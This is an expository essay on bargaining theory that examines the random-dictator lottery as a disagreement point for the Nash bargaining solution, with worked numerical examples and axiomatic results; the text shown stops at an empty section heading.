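# The random-dictator lottery as the disagreement point in Nash bargaining

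## What is a disagreement point, and why does bargaining need one?

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies which deal a group will or should reach when every member could gain from some deal but they want different ones. The outcome depends partly on the *disagreement point*, which is the list of payoffs, one per party, that the parties receive if they agree on nothing. Some writers call it the threat point. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out the standard model and its best-known answer, the Nash solution, which selects the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

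In many negotiations, existing circumstances determine the disagreement point. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes a country that is applying to join the European Union and negotiating the tariff it will charge on the Union's goods in the meantime. If the talks fail, the country keeps its present tariff and stays outside the Union.

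When no fact settles what would happen if bargaining failed, someone has to choose the disagreement point. One proposal uses the *random-dictator lottery*, which selects one party, with stated probabilities, and carries out that party's favourite outcome. Each party's disagreement payoff is its expected payoff from this lottery. Nobody has to hold the lottery, since it is only used as a baseline for measuring gains.

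### Utilities and their scales

Payoffs in this theory are utilities, numbers that represent what a party prefers, including its preferences among lotteries. Nash illustrates with a Mr Smith, who may receive a Buick, a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two. Suppose Smith can rank any two such prospects, his rankings never run in a circle, and a few further conditions of consistency hold. Then there is a utility function on which a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its prizes:

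u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B)

We can measure utility using lotteries. We can set Smith's utility at 0 for keeping his old car and 1 for getting the Cadillac. If he is indifferent between getting a Buick for certain and a lottery that gives him a 60% chance of the Cadillac and otherwise leaves him with his old car, the Buick has utility 0.6.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If u represents Smith's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Similarly, 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Changing the scale never changes the ratio between two differences, so for Smith the step in utility from the old car to the Buick is always one and a half times the step from the Buick to the Cadillac.

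This makes it hard to strike a compromise. A utility of 5 for one party and 3 for another does not show that the first is better off, and adding the two gives a total that depends on arbitrary units. The problem is at least as serious when the parties are not people. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) consider an agent who is unsure which moral theory is right, and treat the theories as parties bargaining over what the agent should do. They assume no privileged zero for any theory and no common unit between theories.

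### Lotteries and the Pareto frontier

With two parties, one can graph each possible outcome as a point, with the first party's utility on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. Kıbrıs imagines a couple deciding between the park and the movies. Say the park gives payoffs of (1, 0) and the movies (0, 1). If the couple can also agree to toss a coin, a fair coin gives them expected payoffs of (½, ½), halfway along the line between the two points, and a biased coin can give them any other point on that line.

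The same holds for any two outcomes, so once lotteries are allowed, the set of feasible payoffs contains the straight line between any two of its points. This makes the set convex, so it has no dents or holes. Nash needs convexity because it guarantees that only one point in the set has the largest product of gains.

If there is also a third outing that each partner values at 0.7, the feasible set becomes a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the same numbers for two moral theories and a good compromise between them. The coin toss is still possible, but both partners would prefer the third outing.

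An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* when no feasible alternative makes one party better off and none worse off, and the set of all such outcomes is the *Pareto frontier*. In the triangle, the frontier consists of the two edges that meet at (0.7, 0.7), and the coin toss is not on it. Without the third outing, the frontier is the straight line from park to movies, and the coin toss is efficient. Whether a lottery over favourites is efficient therefore depends on whether a good enough compromise is available.

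### The Nash solution

Write u₁ for the first party's payoff from a deal and d₁ for its disagreement payoff, and so on up to party n. Among the feasible deals that leave nobody below the disagreement point, the Nash solution is the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

The weighted version raises each gain to a power, with weights w that add up to 1:

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

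Kıbrıs reads the weights as bargaining power, while Greaves and Cotton-Barratt read them as credences, the agent's degrees of belief in the various moral theories. They point out that the weighted formula conveniently gives the same result if a party is split into two identical copies that share its weight.

In the triangle, with equal weights and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the third outing has a product of 0.49, compared with 0.25 for the coin toss. The third outing remains the solution under unequal weights as long as the first party's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, the solution moves along the frontier towards the favourite of the party with more weight.

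Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have nine small objects between them and no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. With Nash's assigned utilities, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. These gains can't be compared, because the two utility scales have no common unit, but the formula gives a definite answer without comparing them. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten raises his gain to 50, but it also raises the product for every other trade tenfold, so the same trade still has the largest product. Adding a constant to his utilities doesn't change his gain, because the constant cancels when one subtracts his disagreement payoff.

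Nash derived the formula from general conditions, or axioms. In the form that Kıbrıs gives them there are four:

- **Pareto efficiency:** the solution lies on the Pareto frontier.
- **Symmetry:** if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they receive equal payoffs.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility does not change which deal the solution selects.
- **Contraction independence:** if some deals drop out but the selected one remains, and the disagreement point stays put, the solution stays too.

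The unweighted Nash solution is the only rule that meets all four axioms. The proof for two parties starts by choosing scales so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible pair of payoffs can then add up to more than 2, because some lottery between such a pair and (1, 1) would yield a product above 1. So the feasible set fits inside a larger, symmetric set that has the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 as its upper edge. In that larger set, (1, 1) is the only point that satisfies symmetry and efficiency, and contraction independence makes it the solution for the original set too. The weighted solutions satisfy every axiom except symmetry.

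Contraction independence is the contested axiom. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, avoids its older name, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", because using that name prejudges whether the lost alternatives were irrelevant. Thomson notes that Nash later expressed misgivings about the axiom, and that Luce and Raiffa criticised it in 1957 because the deals that drop out may be mostly those that favoured one party, in which case the choice arguably ought to shift. Replacing the axiom with a different condition leads to the main rival to Nash's solution, the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which also needs a disagreement point. It is the efficient outcome at which all parties get the same fraction of their greatest possible gain over that point.

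### What the disagreement point does

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish two roles of the disagreement point. It rules out any deal that leaves a party worse off than failing to agree would, and it strengthens the bargaining position of a party that has little to lose if no deal is reached.

The tariff negotiation shows both. In the simplest version that Kıbrıs works through, the tariff t lies between 0 and 1, the candidate country's payoff is t, the Union's is 1 − t, and each gets 0 if the talks fail. The Nash solution is a tariff of ½. Suppose the candidate finds another trading partner, so that failure is worth 0.4 to it. It would now reject any tariff below 0.4. The Nash solution also changes, from ½ to 0.7, where the product (1 − t) × (t − 0.4) is largest. The candidate would still have accepted ½, which beats 0.4, yet it gets 0.7 because of an alternative it never takes up. Whoever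 sets the disagreement point therefore influences which of the acceptable deals is chosen, as well as which deals are ruled out.

We cannot avoid that responsibility by dropping the disagreement point and choosing directly from the feasible set, because the axioms do not allow it. In *Reference functions and possibility theorems for cardinal social choice problems*, Conley, McLean and Wilkie (1996) applied the axioms of three bargaining approaches, including Nash's, to problems without a disagreement point and obtained an impossibility result for each.

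Without a disagreement point, the axioms of efficiency, symmetry, contraction independence and scale invariance contradict each other. Suppose two parties can divide a prize in any proportion, so that their payoffs lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Efficiency and symmetry select the middle, (½, ½). If every division that gives the first party more than half is then ruled out, the middle is still available, so contraction independence keeps it. But doubling both parties' utilities and then subtracting 1 from the second party's turns the remaining line, from (½, ½) to (0, 1), into the original one. Scale invariance therefore requires the middle of the shorter line, (¼, ¾), instead. A disagreement point at (0, 0) removes the contradiction because the same rescaling would move it to (0, −1), so the shorter problem is no longer a rescaled copy of the original.

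Conley and colleagues repair the general case similarly. They add a reference point from which to measure gains, apply the invariance and comparison axioms only between problems that share that point, and recover close counterparts of the bargaining solutions. This restriction matters when the point is computed from the available outcomes, as the random-dictator point is. Removing an outcome may then move the point, in which case Nash's axioms don't require the deal to stay the same.

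### Where the disagreement point comes from

Two firms negotiating a joint venture can each look up what they would earn without it. Even then, choosing the disagreement point can be hard, though facts about the negotiators bear on the choice. For parties who would otherwise play a known game against each other, Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, lists several possibilities: the payoff each can secure whatever the other does, the payoffs at an obvious equilibrium of the game, or the result of threats that each side has reason to make. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied two models in which bargainers take turns making offers. In one, the parties settle because they are impatient; in the other, because the talks might break down. As the impatience or the risk of breakdown becomes negligible, the outcome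 in each model approaches the Nash solution, provided that the utilities and the disagreement point match the reason for settling.

Sometimes the facts of a situation do not determine the disagreement point. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, describes two roommates in the only available apartment in town, negotiating who cleans and when friends may visit. If they fail to agree, they still have to live together and some pattern will develop, but nothing in the situation determines which one. Vartiainen adds that when theorists hand the problem to an impartial arbitrator, they typically do not explain why the disagreement point they chose would result without a deal.

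A designer who combines many people's values into a single rule, whether for a public decision or for the conduct of an AI system, is in a weaker position still. The people never negotiate, so none of them can break off talks. If the procedure produced no compromise, the result would depend on what the designer did next, and any next step would suit some of the people better than others. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the same point about moral theories. They say that talk of theories bargaining is "only metaphorical", that there is no obvious fact about what would happen without agreement, and that the task is to select a disagreement point that makes the resulting method a good one. The designer therefore has to justify the choice of disagreement point.

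Their list of reasonably natural choices supplies the three candidates that recur below:

- The **status quo** is the list of payoffs from some outcome specified in advance, such as doing nothing.
- The **worst point** is the list of each party's lowest payoff, taken either over all feasible outcomes or over the Pareto frontier only.
- The **random-dictator point** is each party's expected payoff from the random-dictator lottery.

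Using the status quo as the disagreement point requires deciding what counts as doing nothing, which the bargaining problem does not specify. The worst point can be calculated from the feasible outcomes and the parties' utilities alone. The random-dictator point requires only those and the probability that each party is chosen as dictator.

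## How is the random-dictator point worked out?

To compute the random-dictator point, write xⱼ for party j's favourite outcome and pⱼ for the probability that the lottery selects party j. Party i's disagreement payoff is then

dᵢ = p₁ × uᵢ(x₁) + p₂ × uᵢ(x₂) + … + pₙ × uᵢ(xₙ)

or, for short, dᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ uᵢ(xⱼ).

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal jointly own an empty building and can turn it into a library, a gym, a market or a concert hall. Each of them has a utility scale that runs from 0 for the worst option to 10 for the best:

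| | Library | Gym | Market | Concert hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Bob | 5 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Cal | 0 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Ann would choose the library, Bob the gym and Cal the market. If each has a one-in-three chance of being the dictator, their disagreement payoffs are:

- Ann: (10 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 4
- Bob: (5 + 10 + 0) / 3 = 5
- Cal: (0 + 8 + 10) / 3 = 6

The concert hall is not used in this calculation because it is nobody's favourite. It is still the Nash solution, because it gives Ann, Bob and Cal gains of 3, 2 and 2 over the lottery, for a product of 12, and no other option or mixture of options gives a larger product.

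If the probabilities are instead 0.5 for Ann, 0.3 for Bob and 0.2 for Cal, the disagreement payoffs become 5.4, 5.5 and 4.4. Bob's payoff rises even though he is less likely to be the dictator, because Cal has lost some probability to Ann, and Bob values Ann's library at 5 and Cal's market at 0. A party's disagreement payoff therefore depends both on its own probability and on how much it likes the favourites of the parties with high probabilities.

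The formula, like the Nash solution, doesn't require a common unit of utility, because each payoff is an average across a single row of the table.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of averaging what each party would take if it were in charge is almost as old as Nash's solution. According to Esteban and Sákovics's *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict* (2008), Raiffa proposed in 1953 that two parties each take half of their most preferred allocation, then half of their most preferred allocation of what remains, and so on. They object that Raiffa justified the one-half share only by "some vague consideration of 'fairness'".

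Later theorists used the average of the dictators' outcomes as a standard for judging other solutions. Myerson (1984) based a generalised Nash solution on three axioms, including a "random-dictatorship axiom", in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*. In *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, De Clippel (2004) described the average as a natural reference point when the players have equal bargaining abilities, and credited Moulin with using it earlier, in 1983.

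De Clippel's dictators, however, must each leave the others at least their disagreement payoffs. Salamanca illustrates this in *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* with an object that is worth nothing to its seller and $10 to the only buyer. As dictator, the seller would set a price of $10, because the buyer could refuse to pay more. The buyer would set a price of $0. A fair coin toss between the two prices gives each an expected gain of $5.

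This kind of dictatorship cannot supply a missing disagreement point, because what the dictators may choose depends on that point. Under the random-dictator point, the dictator may choose any feasible outcome, so the result depends more on which outcomes count as feasible. If a price of $1,000 is included, a seller with full control would choose it, which would lower the buyer's disagreement payoff. If prices have no upper limit, the seller has no favourite outcome and the random-dictator point is undefined.

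Esteban and Sákovics came close to the unconditional version. In a working paper, *Endogenous bargaining power* (2002), they replaced the fixed disagreement point with a function that gives the result of open conflict for any set of feasible payoffs. The 2008 version adds a worked example in which two parties fight over a prize worth 1 and the winner takes all of it. The parties have strengths σ₁ and σ₂, which add up to 1, and each chooses how much effort to put in. In equilibrium they put in equal effort and party i wins with probability σᵢ. Its expected payoff is

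σᵢ − σ₁σ₂/α

where α is a number above 2 that describes how steeply the cost of effort rises. The first term is exactly what party i would expect from a random-dictator lottery with probabilities σ₁ and σ₂, and the second is the cost of fighting. With equal strengths and α = 3, each party expects about 0.42, compared with 0.5 from a free lottery. But Esteban and Sákovics insist that a modeller may not choose the disagreement function, because it describes a conflict that would really take place. A designer who adopts the random-dictator point does choose it.

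Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, appears to have been the first to make the lottery itself the consequence of failing to agree. Soileau considers two parties with no definite disagreement point. If they do not agree, a draw with equal chances selects one of them, and that party picks any feasible bargain, subject to a rule about ties. Call the first party's choice (x_max, y) and the second party's choice (x, y_max). The expected threat is the midpoint between them:

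t = (½(x_max + x), ½(y + y_max))

This is the general formula for two parties with equal probabilities. Soileau then discards every deal that gives either party less than t and repeats the procedure on the remaining deals, rather than maximising the Nash product.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss the lottery together with the Nash product. In their version the probabilities can be unequal, because each moral theory's chance of selection equals the agent's credence in it. The same credences are also the exponents in the weighted Nash product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not choose among their three candidates for the disagreement point, and most of their worked examples use the worst point. In their 2019 draft they tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to maximising expected moral value, but in the abstract of the 2024 published version they leave that comparison open. Neither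 Soileau nor Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that the random-dictator point is the right disagreement point for the Nash solution.

### When a dictator has several favourites

The formula assumes that each theory has one favourite option. If a theory ranks two or more options equally at the top, the point is undefined unless every other theory is also indifferent between those options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note this problem but set it aside.

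It can matter a great deal. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal discover a fifth option, which is a library with market stalls in the entrance. Ann doesn't mind the stalls, so she values it at 10, the same as the plain library. Bob values it at 2 and Cal at 9. The other favourites are unchanged, and the probabilities are equal again. The random-dictator point now depends on which library Ann would pick:

| If Ann is the dictator | Ann | Bob | Cal |
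|---|---|---|---|
| She picks the plain library | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| She picks the library with stalls | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Bob or Cal picks for her, with equal chances | 4 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

In the first row, the concert hall is still the Nash solution. In the second, Cal would reject it, because it gives him 8 and the lottery gives him 9. No deal would make all three better off than the lottery. So whether the parties have anything to gain from a compromise depends on a choice that makes no difference to Ann.

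With two parties, Soileau's rule requires a dictator who has several equally favoured options to choose the one that the other party likes best. Such an option always exists, because Soileau assumes that the set of feasible payoffs is bounded and includes its own boundary.

With three parties, the rule can fail to give an answer. Ann can help Bob by leaving out the stalls or help Cal by putting them in, but she can't do both. Requiring only that she choose a Pareto-efficient favourite doesn't determine her choice here, because both libraries are Pareto-efficient.

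Another repair is *random priority*, also called random serial dictatorship. The lottery draws the parties in a random order. The first party keeps only its favourite options, the second keeps the ones it likes best among those, and so on. Each party is indifferent among any options left at the end, so the payoffs are always definite. For two parties, random priority gives the same result as Soileau's rule, because only the other party is left to break the tie. In the three-party example, if Ann is drawn first, Bob and Cal are equally likely to come second. Bob would choose the plain library and Cal the one with stalls, which gives the third row of the table. The concert hall is acceptable to everyone again, though Cal gains only 0.5 from it. If the parties have unequal weights, the natural extension is to draw each later party with probability proportional to its weight among those that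 remain.

Giving each of Ann's favourites an equal chance would be simpler and here produces the same numbers as random priority, but the result would depend on how finely we divide the options. If the stalls could be red or blue and nobody cared which, random priority would give the same result as before. With equal chances, Ann would have three favourites, two of them with stalls, so Cal's disagreement payoff would rise from 7.5 to 8 and he would have nothing to gain from the concert hall.

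Near-ties cause a related problem that no tie-breaking rule solves. If Ann very slightly prefers the plain library, the point is (4, 5, 6), but if she very slightly prefers the stalls, it is (4, 4, 9). A tiny change in one party's preferences can therefore move another party's disagreement payoff by almost a third of its scale. Near-ties are likely to be common when there are many options and each party cares about only some of their features.

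### Replacing the lottery by its expectation

The formula replaces the lottery with a fixed number for each party, its expected payoff. A party that maximises expected utility values the lottery at exactly that number. Soileau assumes that the parties value the lottery this way and concludes that none will accept a deal worth less to it than its expected payoff.

The average has to be of utilities. Suppose a lottery gives a party an equal chance of £100 or nothing, and the party's utility is the square root of the money it receives. The lottery's expected utility is 5, the same as the utility of £25 for certain. Using the utility of the average sum, £50, would overstate the party's disagreement payoff.

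Some parties don't evaluate lotteries by expected utility. A party might instead judge a lottery by its worst possible result. If Ann did this, the lottery over the library, the gym and the market would be worth 0 to her instead of 4. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every moral theory handles empirical risk by expected utility. They acknowledge that some theories do not, and say they do not know how to adapt bargaining theory to them.

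Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also describe a case that may seem to count against treating a lottery like a certain outcome. James has a charitable budget and is undecided between a moral theory that favours fighting poverty and one that favours animal welfare. Suppose each theory's utility is proportional to the money that goes to its cause. Then each theory has the same expected utility whether James splits the budget in half or tosses a coin for all of it, so the Nash solution doesn't distinguish between the two options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy to toss the coin. They suggest that either the utilities in such cases are not proportional to the money, or splitting is not really better.

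If the first explanation is right, the expectation is still correct, but the lottery is a worse fallback for each theory than a split would be. Suppose each theory's utility is the square root of the share that goes to its cause. An even split is then worth about 0.71 to each, and the coin toss 0.5. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) discusses a form of bargaining in which each theory receives a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in it. If theories that reach no deal can spend their shares, the fallback is a split budget, which is possible only when the thing in dispute can be divided.

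A different difficulty arises if the parties can talk again after the draw. *Nash's bargaining solution when the disagreement point is random* (Smorodinsky, 2005) studies two parties who do not know what their disagreement point will be. If they fail to agree, they learn which point was drawn and get a second chance to make a deal.

The couple choosing between the park, the movies and a third outing shows why this matters. Suppose that if they make no plan, one of them will have the car and go out alone, which is worth 0.6 to the driver and 0 to the partner at home. Each is equally likely to have the car, so each has an average disagreement payoff of 0.3. But they can still bargain once they know who has the car, and the Nash solution would then give that person 0.8 and the other about 0.47. Each therefore expects about 0.63 from waiting and would refuse an early deal worth 0.5, even though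 that is more than the average disagreement payoff of 0.3.

Smorodinsky nevertheless derives the average from a set of axioms. The crucial one, "replaceability", requires every random disagreement point to have a fixed point that leads to the same deal, whatever the set of feasible payoffs. The axiom does not require that fixed point to be the average, but together with the standard axioms, a continuity condition and a condition that prevents either party from being sure to prefer waiting, it implies that the fixed point must be the average and that the deal must be the Nash solution measured from there. Smorodinsky shows by example that several solutions are possible without replaceability. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, examines other axioms for this kind of uncertainty and obtains a family of solutions that includes Nash's.

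A second round of talks after the draw makes no difference to the random-dictator lottery as long as every dictator would choose a Pareto-efficient outcome. Once the draw has selected Bob and he has chosen the gym, any change that helped Ann or Cal would make someone else worse off, so each party's expected payoff from waiting is exactly the average that the formula gives. A party with a single favourite always chooses efficiently, but one with several might not, and the others could then ask it for a change that helps them without making it worse off. Soileau's rule for two parties and random priority for any number both prevent this by leaving no such change available.

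## What does it guarantee each party?

If the parties can use lotteries, the random-dictator point is always feasible, because they could reach it by holding the lottery. The Nash solution considers only deals that leave nobody below the disagreement point, and there might be no such deal if that point were not feasible.

Without lotteries, it can be impossible to give every party at least their random-dictator payoff. Suppose two people disagree about a single yes-or-no question, and each values their preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. Each has a random-dictator payoff of ½, but either answer gives one of them 0. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, found the same problem in groups that must decide several issues at once. In a group of n members, no rule can always give every member a proportional share, which is 1/n of what that member would get by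 deciding every issue alone. They defined weaker standards, such as coming within one issue of a proportional share, and showed that the outcome with the largest product of utilities meets or approximates them.

### The floor under each party's payoff

Let each party's utility run from 0 for its worst feasible outcome to 1 for its best. With probability pᵢ, party i is the dictator and gets 1. Otherwise another party's favourite goes ahead, and that is worth at least 0 to party i. So

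dᵢ = pᵢ × 1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼ uᵢ(xⱼ) ≥ pᵢ

Any deal that the Nash solution may select gives party i a utility of at least dᵢ, and therefore at least pᵢ if its utility runs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. On any other scale, the party's utility is at least a fraction pᵢ of the way from its worst outcome to its best.

The sum in the middle of the formula, which we can call the *spill-over*, is what party i gets from other parties' turns as dictator. When Ann, Bob and Cal chose a use for their building, each had a one-in-three chance of control, worth 3.3 by itself on their ten-point scales. Spill-over raised Cal's disagreement payoff to 6, but Ann's only to 4.

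Parties that share a favourite pool their probabilities. If 60 of 100 equally weighted people have the same favourite, each of them has a floor of at least 0.6. *Fair mixing* (2017) contains a related principle for groups that choose a mixture of public outcomes. Each of n people holds 1/n of the decision power, and any s of them can combine their shares and impose a mixture of their choice with probability s/n. The random-dictator lottery pools shares only among people with the same favourite. If ten people have ten different favourites but all like the same second choice, the lottery gives that second choice no chance, and the ten benefit from each other's shares only to the extent that they like each other's favourites.

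Rescaling or shifting a party's utility does not change the outcome the Nash solution selects, as long as the disagreement point changes in the same way. The random-dictator point meets this condition. If uᵢ becomes auᵢ + b, then dᵢ becomes adᵢ + b, because the lottery's probabilities add up to 1.

### Adding an option that nobody should choose

An option is Pareto-dominated if some alternative is at least as good for every party and better for at least one. Such an option can't be any party's only favourite, so adding it doesn't move the random-dictator point if every party has a unique favourite. Random priority extends this result to ties. If a dominated option ties for the top of one party's ranking, some party later in the order will prefer the alternative and discard the dominated option.

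The worst point is less stable if we take it over all feasible outcomes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and divides his credence between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He receives four applications:

| | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
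| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are plainly not a contender, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Abdullah should decide as if nobody had proposed them. Suppose his credence is evenly split. Without the rat experiments, the worst point is (10, 0), and the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease, with gains of 5 and 9 and a product of 45. With them, the worst point is (−50, 0), and the product is 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease and 60 × 10 = 600 for cash transfers. Adding the rat experiments therefore weakens the bargaining position of the theory that cares about rats, and the Nash solution switches to cash transfers, the favourite of the humans-only theory.

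The random-dictator point is (15, 5) with or without the fourth application. The Nash solution from there is a lottery with a 7/9 chance of eradicating the disease and a 2/9 chance of the leaflets, worth about 16.1 to the all-species theory and 7 to the humans-only theory. The worst point over the Pareto frontier also stays at (10, 0), which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see as a reason to prefer it to the worst point over all options. The example therefore gives no reason to choose between the frontier's worst point and the random-dictator point. A new option does move the random-dictator point if it becomes a party's favourite, even if the final compromise doesn't include it.

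### A floor in expectation

The guarantee applies to a party's expected payoff. The actual payoff can be lower, because the compromise may itself be a lottery. If the couple from earlier can choose only between the park and the movies, the Nash solution from the random-dictator point is to toss a coin. Each partner has an expected payoff of ½, but one of them will get 0. If the compromise is a single option, like the concert hall, each partner is certain to get the expected payoff.

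In *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining*, Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin (2021) compared what different procedures can guarantee a person when everyone else acts against that person's interests. An ordinary random dictatorship among n people guarantees each person a 1/n chance of their best outcome, but in the worst case they get their worst outcome the rest of the time. Under voting by veto, if there are more options than people, each person can strike out at least one, so nobody ends up with the outcome they like least. If Ann, Bob and Cal each veto the option they value at 0, they remove the gym, the market and the library, which leaves the concert hall.

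Bogomolnaia and colleagues think that vetoes suit choosing an expensive infrastructure project or a person to hold a position for life, and that random dictatorship suits dividing time between activities, where a 30% chance can become 30% of the time. By that standard, a minimum guaranteed only in expectation is least reassuring when a group makes a single choice that it can't divide or undo.

The floor also depends less and less on a party's own share of control as the number of parties grows. With n equally likely dictators,

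dᵢ = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × (the average value to party i of the other parties' favourites)

For one person among a million, the first term is 0.000001, so someone who values other people's favourites at 0.6 on average has a disagreement payoff of about 0.6. Someone who values all of them at 0 has almost no protection. In a large population, the random-dictator point therefore protects a minority with a shared favourite roughly in proportion to its size, but protects an isolated person only to the extent that they value other people's favourites.

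When there are at least as many people as options, a lottery that gives every option the same chance has a better worst case than the random-dictator lottery. Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that, in that case, its guarantee is better than that of any other procedure that treats all people alike and all options alike. If a million people choose among four options, each person has a one-in-four chance of getting their favourite, even if everyone else opposes it. But this lottery ignores how many people want each option. It also depends on how we count the options, so adding a dominated option would change everyone's expected payoff.

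### How much of the floor comes from the Nash formula itself

Part of the guarantee holds whatever disagreement point we use. Let d be any disagreement point that some deal improves on for everyone, let s be the Nash solution from d with equal weights, and let v be any feasible deal. Because the feasible set is convex, the parties could move a small step from s towards v. That step can't increase the product of gains, since s already has the largest. The logarithm of the product changes at the rate Σᵢ (vᵢ − sᵢ)/(sᵢ − dᵢ), so this sum is at most 0. Adding 1 to each of its n terms gives

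Σᵢ (vᵢ − dᵢ)/(sᵢ − dᵢ) ≤ n

Now let v be the best deal for party i among those that leave every other party at its disagreement payoff or above. None of the terms is negative, so party i's term can't be more than n by itself. Therefore

sᵢ − dᵢ ≥ (vᵢ − dᵢ)/n

Every party gets at least 1/n of its greatest possible gain. By the same argument, party i gets at least the fraction wᵢ in the weighted version.

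*Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (2022) states a case of this for people sharing divisible goods. If nobody's disagreement payoff is above 0, the allocation with the largest product gives each of N people at least 1/N of the value they would get from having all the goods.

The result means that other disagreement points can also guarantee each party at least pᵢ, its probability in the lottery. Suppose we measure gains from the worst point over all outcomes. No outcome leaves anyone below that point, so a party's greatest possible gain is the whole distance from 0 to 1. If the weights equal the lottery's probabilities, the Nash solution then gives each party at least pᵢ. The worst point over the Pareto frontier gives the same floor if each party has a unique favourite. Unlike the random-dictator point, neither of these points guarantees the spill-over.

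With the status quo as the disagreement point, party i may not be guaranteed even pᵢ. In the tariff negotiation, once the candidate country had another trading partner, the Nash solution gave the European Union 0.3. If each side had an even chance of dictating the tariff, the Union would expect ½.

When d is the random-dictator point, the inequality adds a second guarantee. Ann's disagreement payoff is 4. As long as Bob gets at least 5 and Cal at least 6, the most she can get is 7.75, from a lottery with a 75% chance of the concert hall and a 25% chance of the library. The Nash solution must give her at least 4 plus a third of the difference, which is 5.25, and in this case it gives her 7.

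### Midpoint domination

*Midpoint domination* requires a bargaining solution to give each party at least its expected payoff from a lottery that makes one party dictator, with equal chances for all. The dictator takes its best outcome that gives the others no less than their disagreement payoffs. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, traces the axiom to Sobel, who proved in 1981 that the Nash solution satisfies it.

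In 1983, Moulin proved that the Nash solution is the only one that satisfies both midpoint domination and contraction independence. Rachmilevitch calls this probably the simplest and most elegant axiomatic case for Nash's formula. Midpoint domination replaces Nash's axioms of efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance.

To prove the theorem, we use the inequality above, which describes a flat boundary that touches the feasible set at the Nash solution s and has the whole set on one side. We then enlarge the set by adding every deal on that side, within some large limit. In the enlarged set, party i, as dictator, gains n(sᵢ − dᵢ) by leaving the others at their disagreement payoffs. Each party is dictator with probability 1/n, so the average of the dictators' outcomes is s. Since s is also efficient in the enlarged set, it is the only deal there that satisfies midpoint domination. By contraction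 independence, s must still be chosen when we remove the added deals.

de Clippel replaced contraction independence with a condition on the disagreement point. Suppose a solution selects the deal σ. If the disagreement point then moves part of the way towards σ, the solution must still select σ. He proved that the Nash solution is the only one that satisfies this condition, called disagreement point convexity, and midpoint domination.

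The idea of the proof is to move the disagreement point almost all the way to σ. With two parties and a smooth frontier, the frontier near σ looks like a straight line, so the deals both parties would still accept form a small region that is almost a triangle. The average of the two dictators' outcomes lies at the middle of the triangle's sloping side, so by midpoint domination σ must be there too. If we choose utility scales that make the frontier slope down at 45 degrees there, σ must give both parties equal gains over the disagreement point. It also has the largest total utility on those scales, because the straight line touches the feasible set at σ. Harsanyi showed in 1959 that only the Nash solution combines equal gains with the largest total in this way.

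The frontier can have corners with two parties, but with more parties de Clippel has to assume it is smooth, because many different flat boundaries can touch a set at a corner. Unequal weights also need a different axiom, and according to *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, Anbarci and Sun characterised the weighted Nash solution by replacing midpoint domination with another requirement.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also satisfies midpoint domination under the same assumptions, so midpoint domination alone does not favour Nash's formula. A lottery among the dictators' outcomes gives every party 1/n of its greatest possible gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives all parties the largest feasible equal fraction of their greatest possible gains, which is at least 1/n because the lottery is feasible. *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) derives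 the solution from midpoint domination, efficiency and two further axioms, one of which requires that a party not lose when the feasible set expands in its favour.

These theorems don't determine where to put the disagreement point, because their dictators must respect one that is already given. They support using Nash's formula with some disagreement point, but they are not evidence that the point should come from a lottery among unconstrained dictators.

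### When one party benefits from another's favourite

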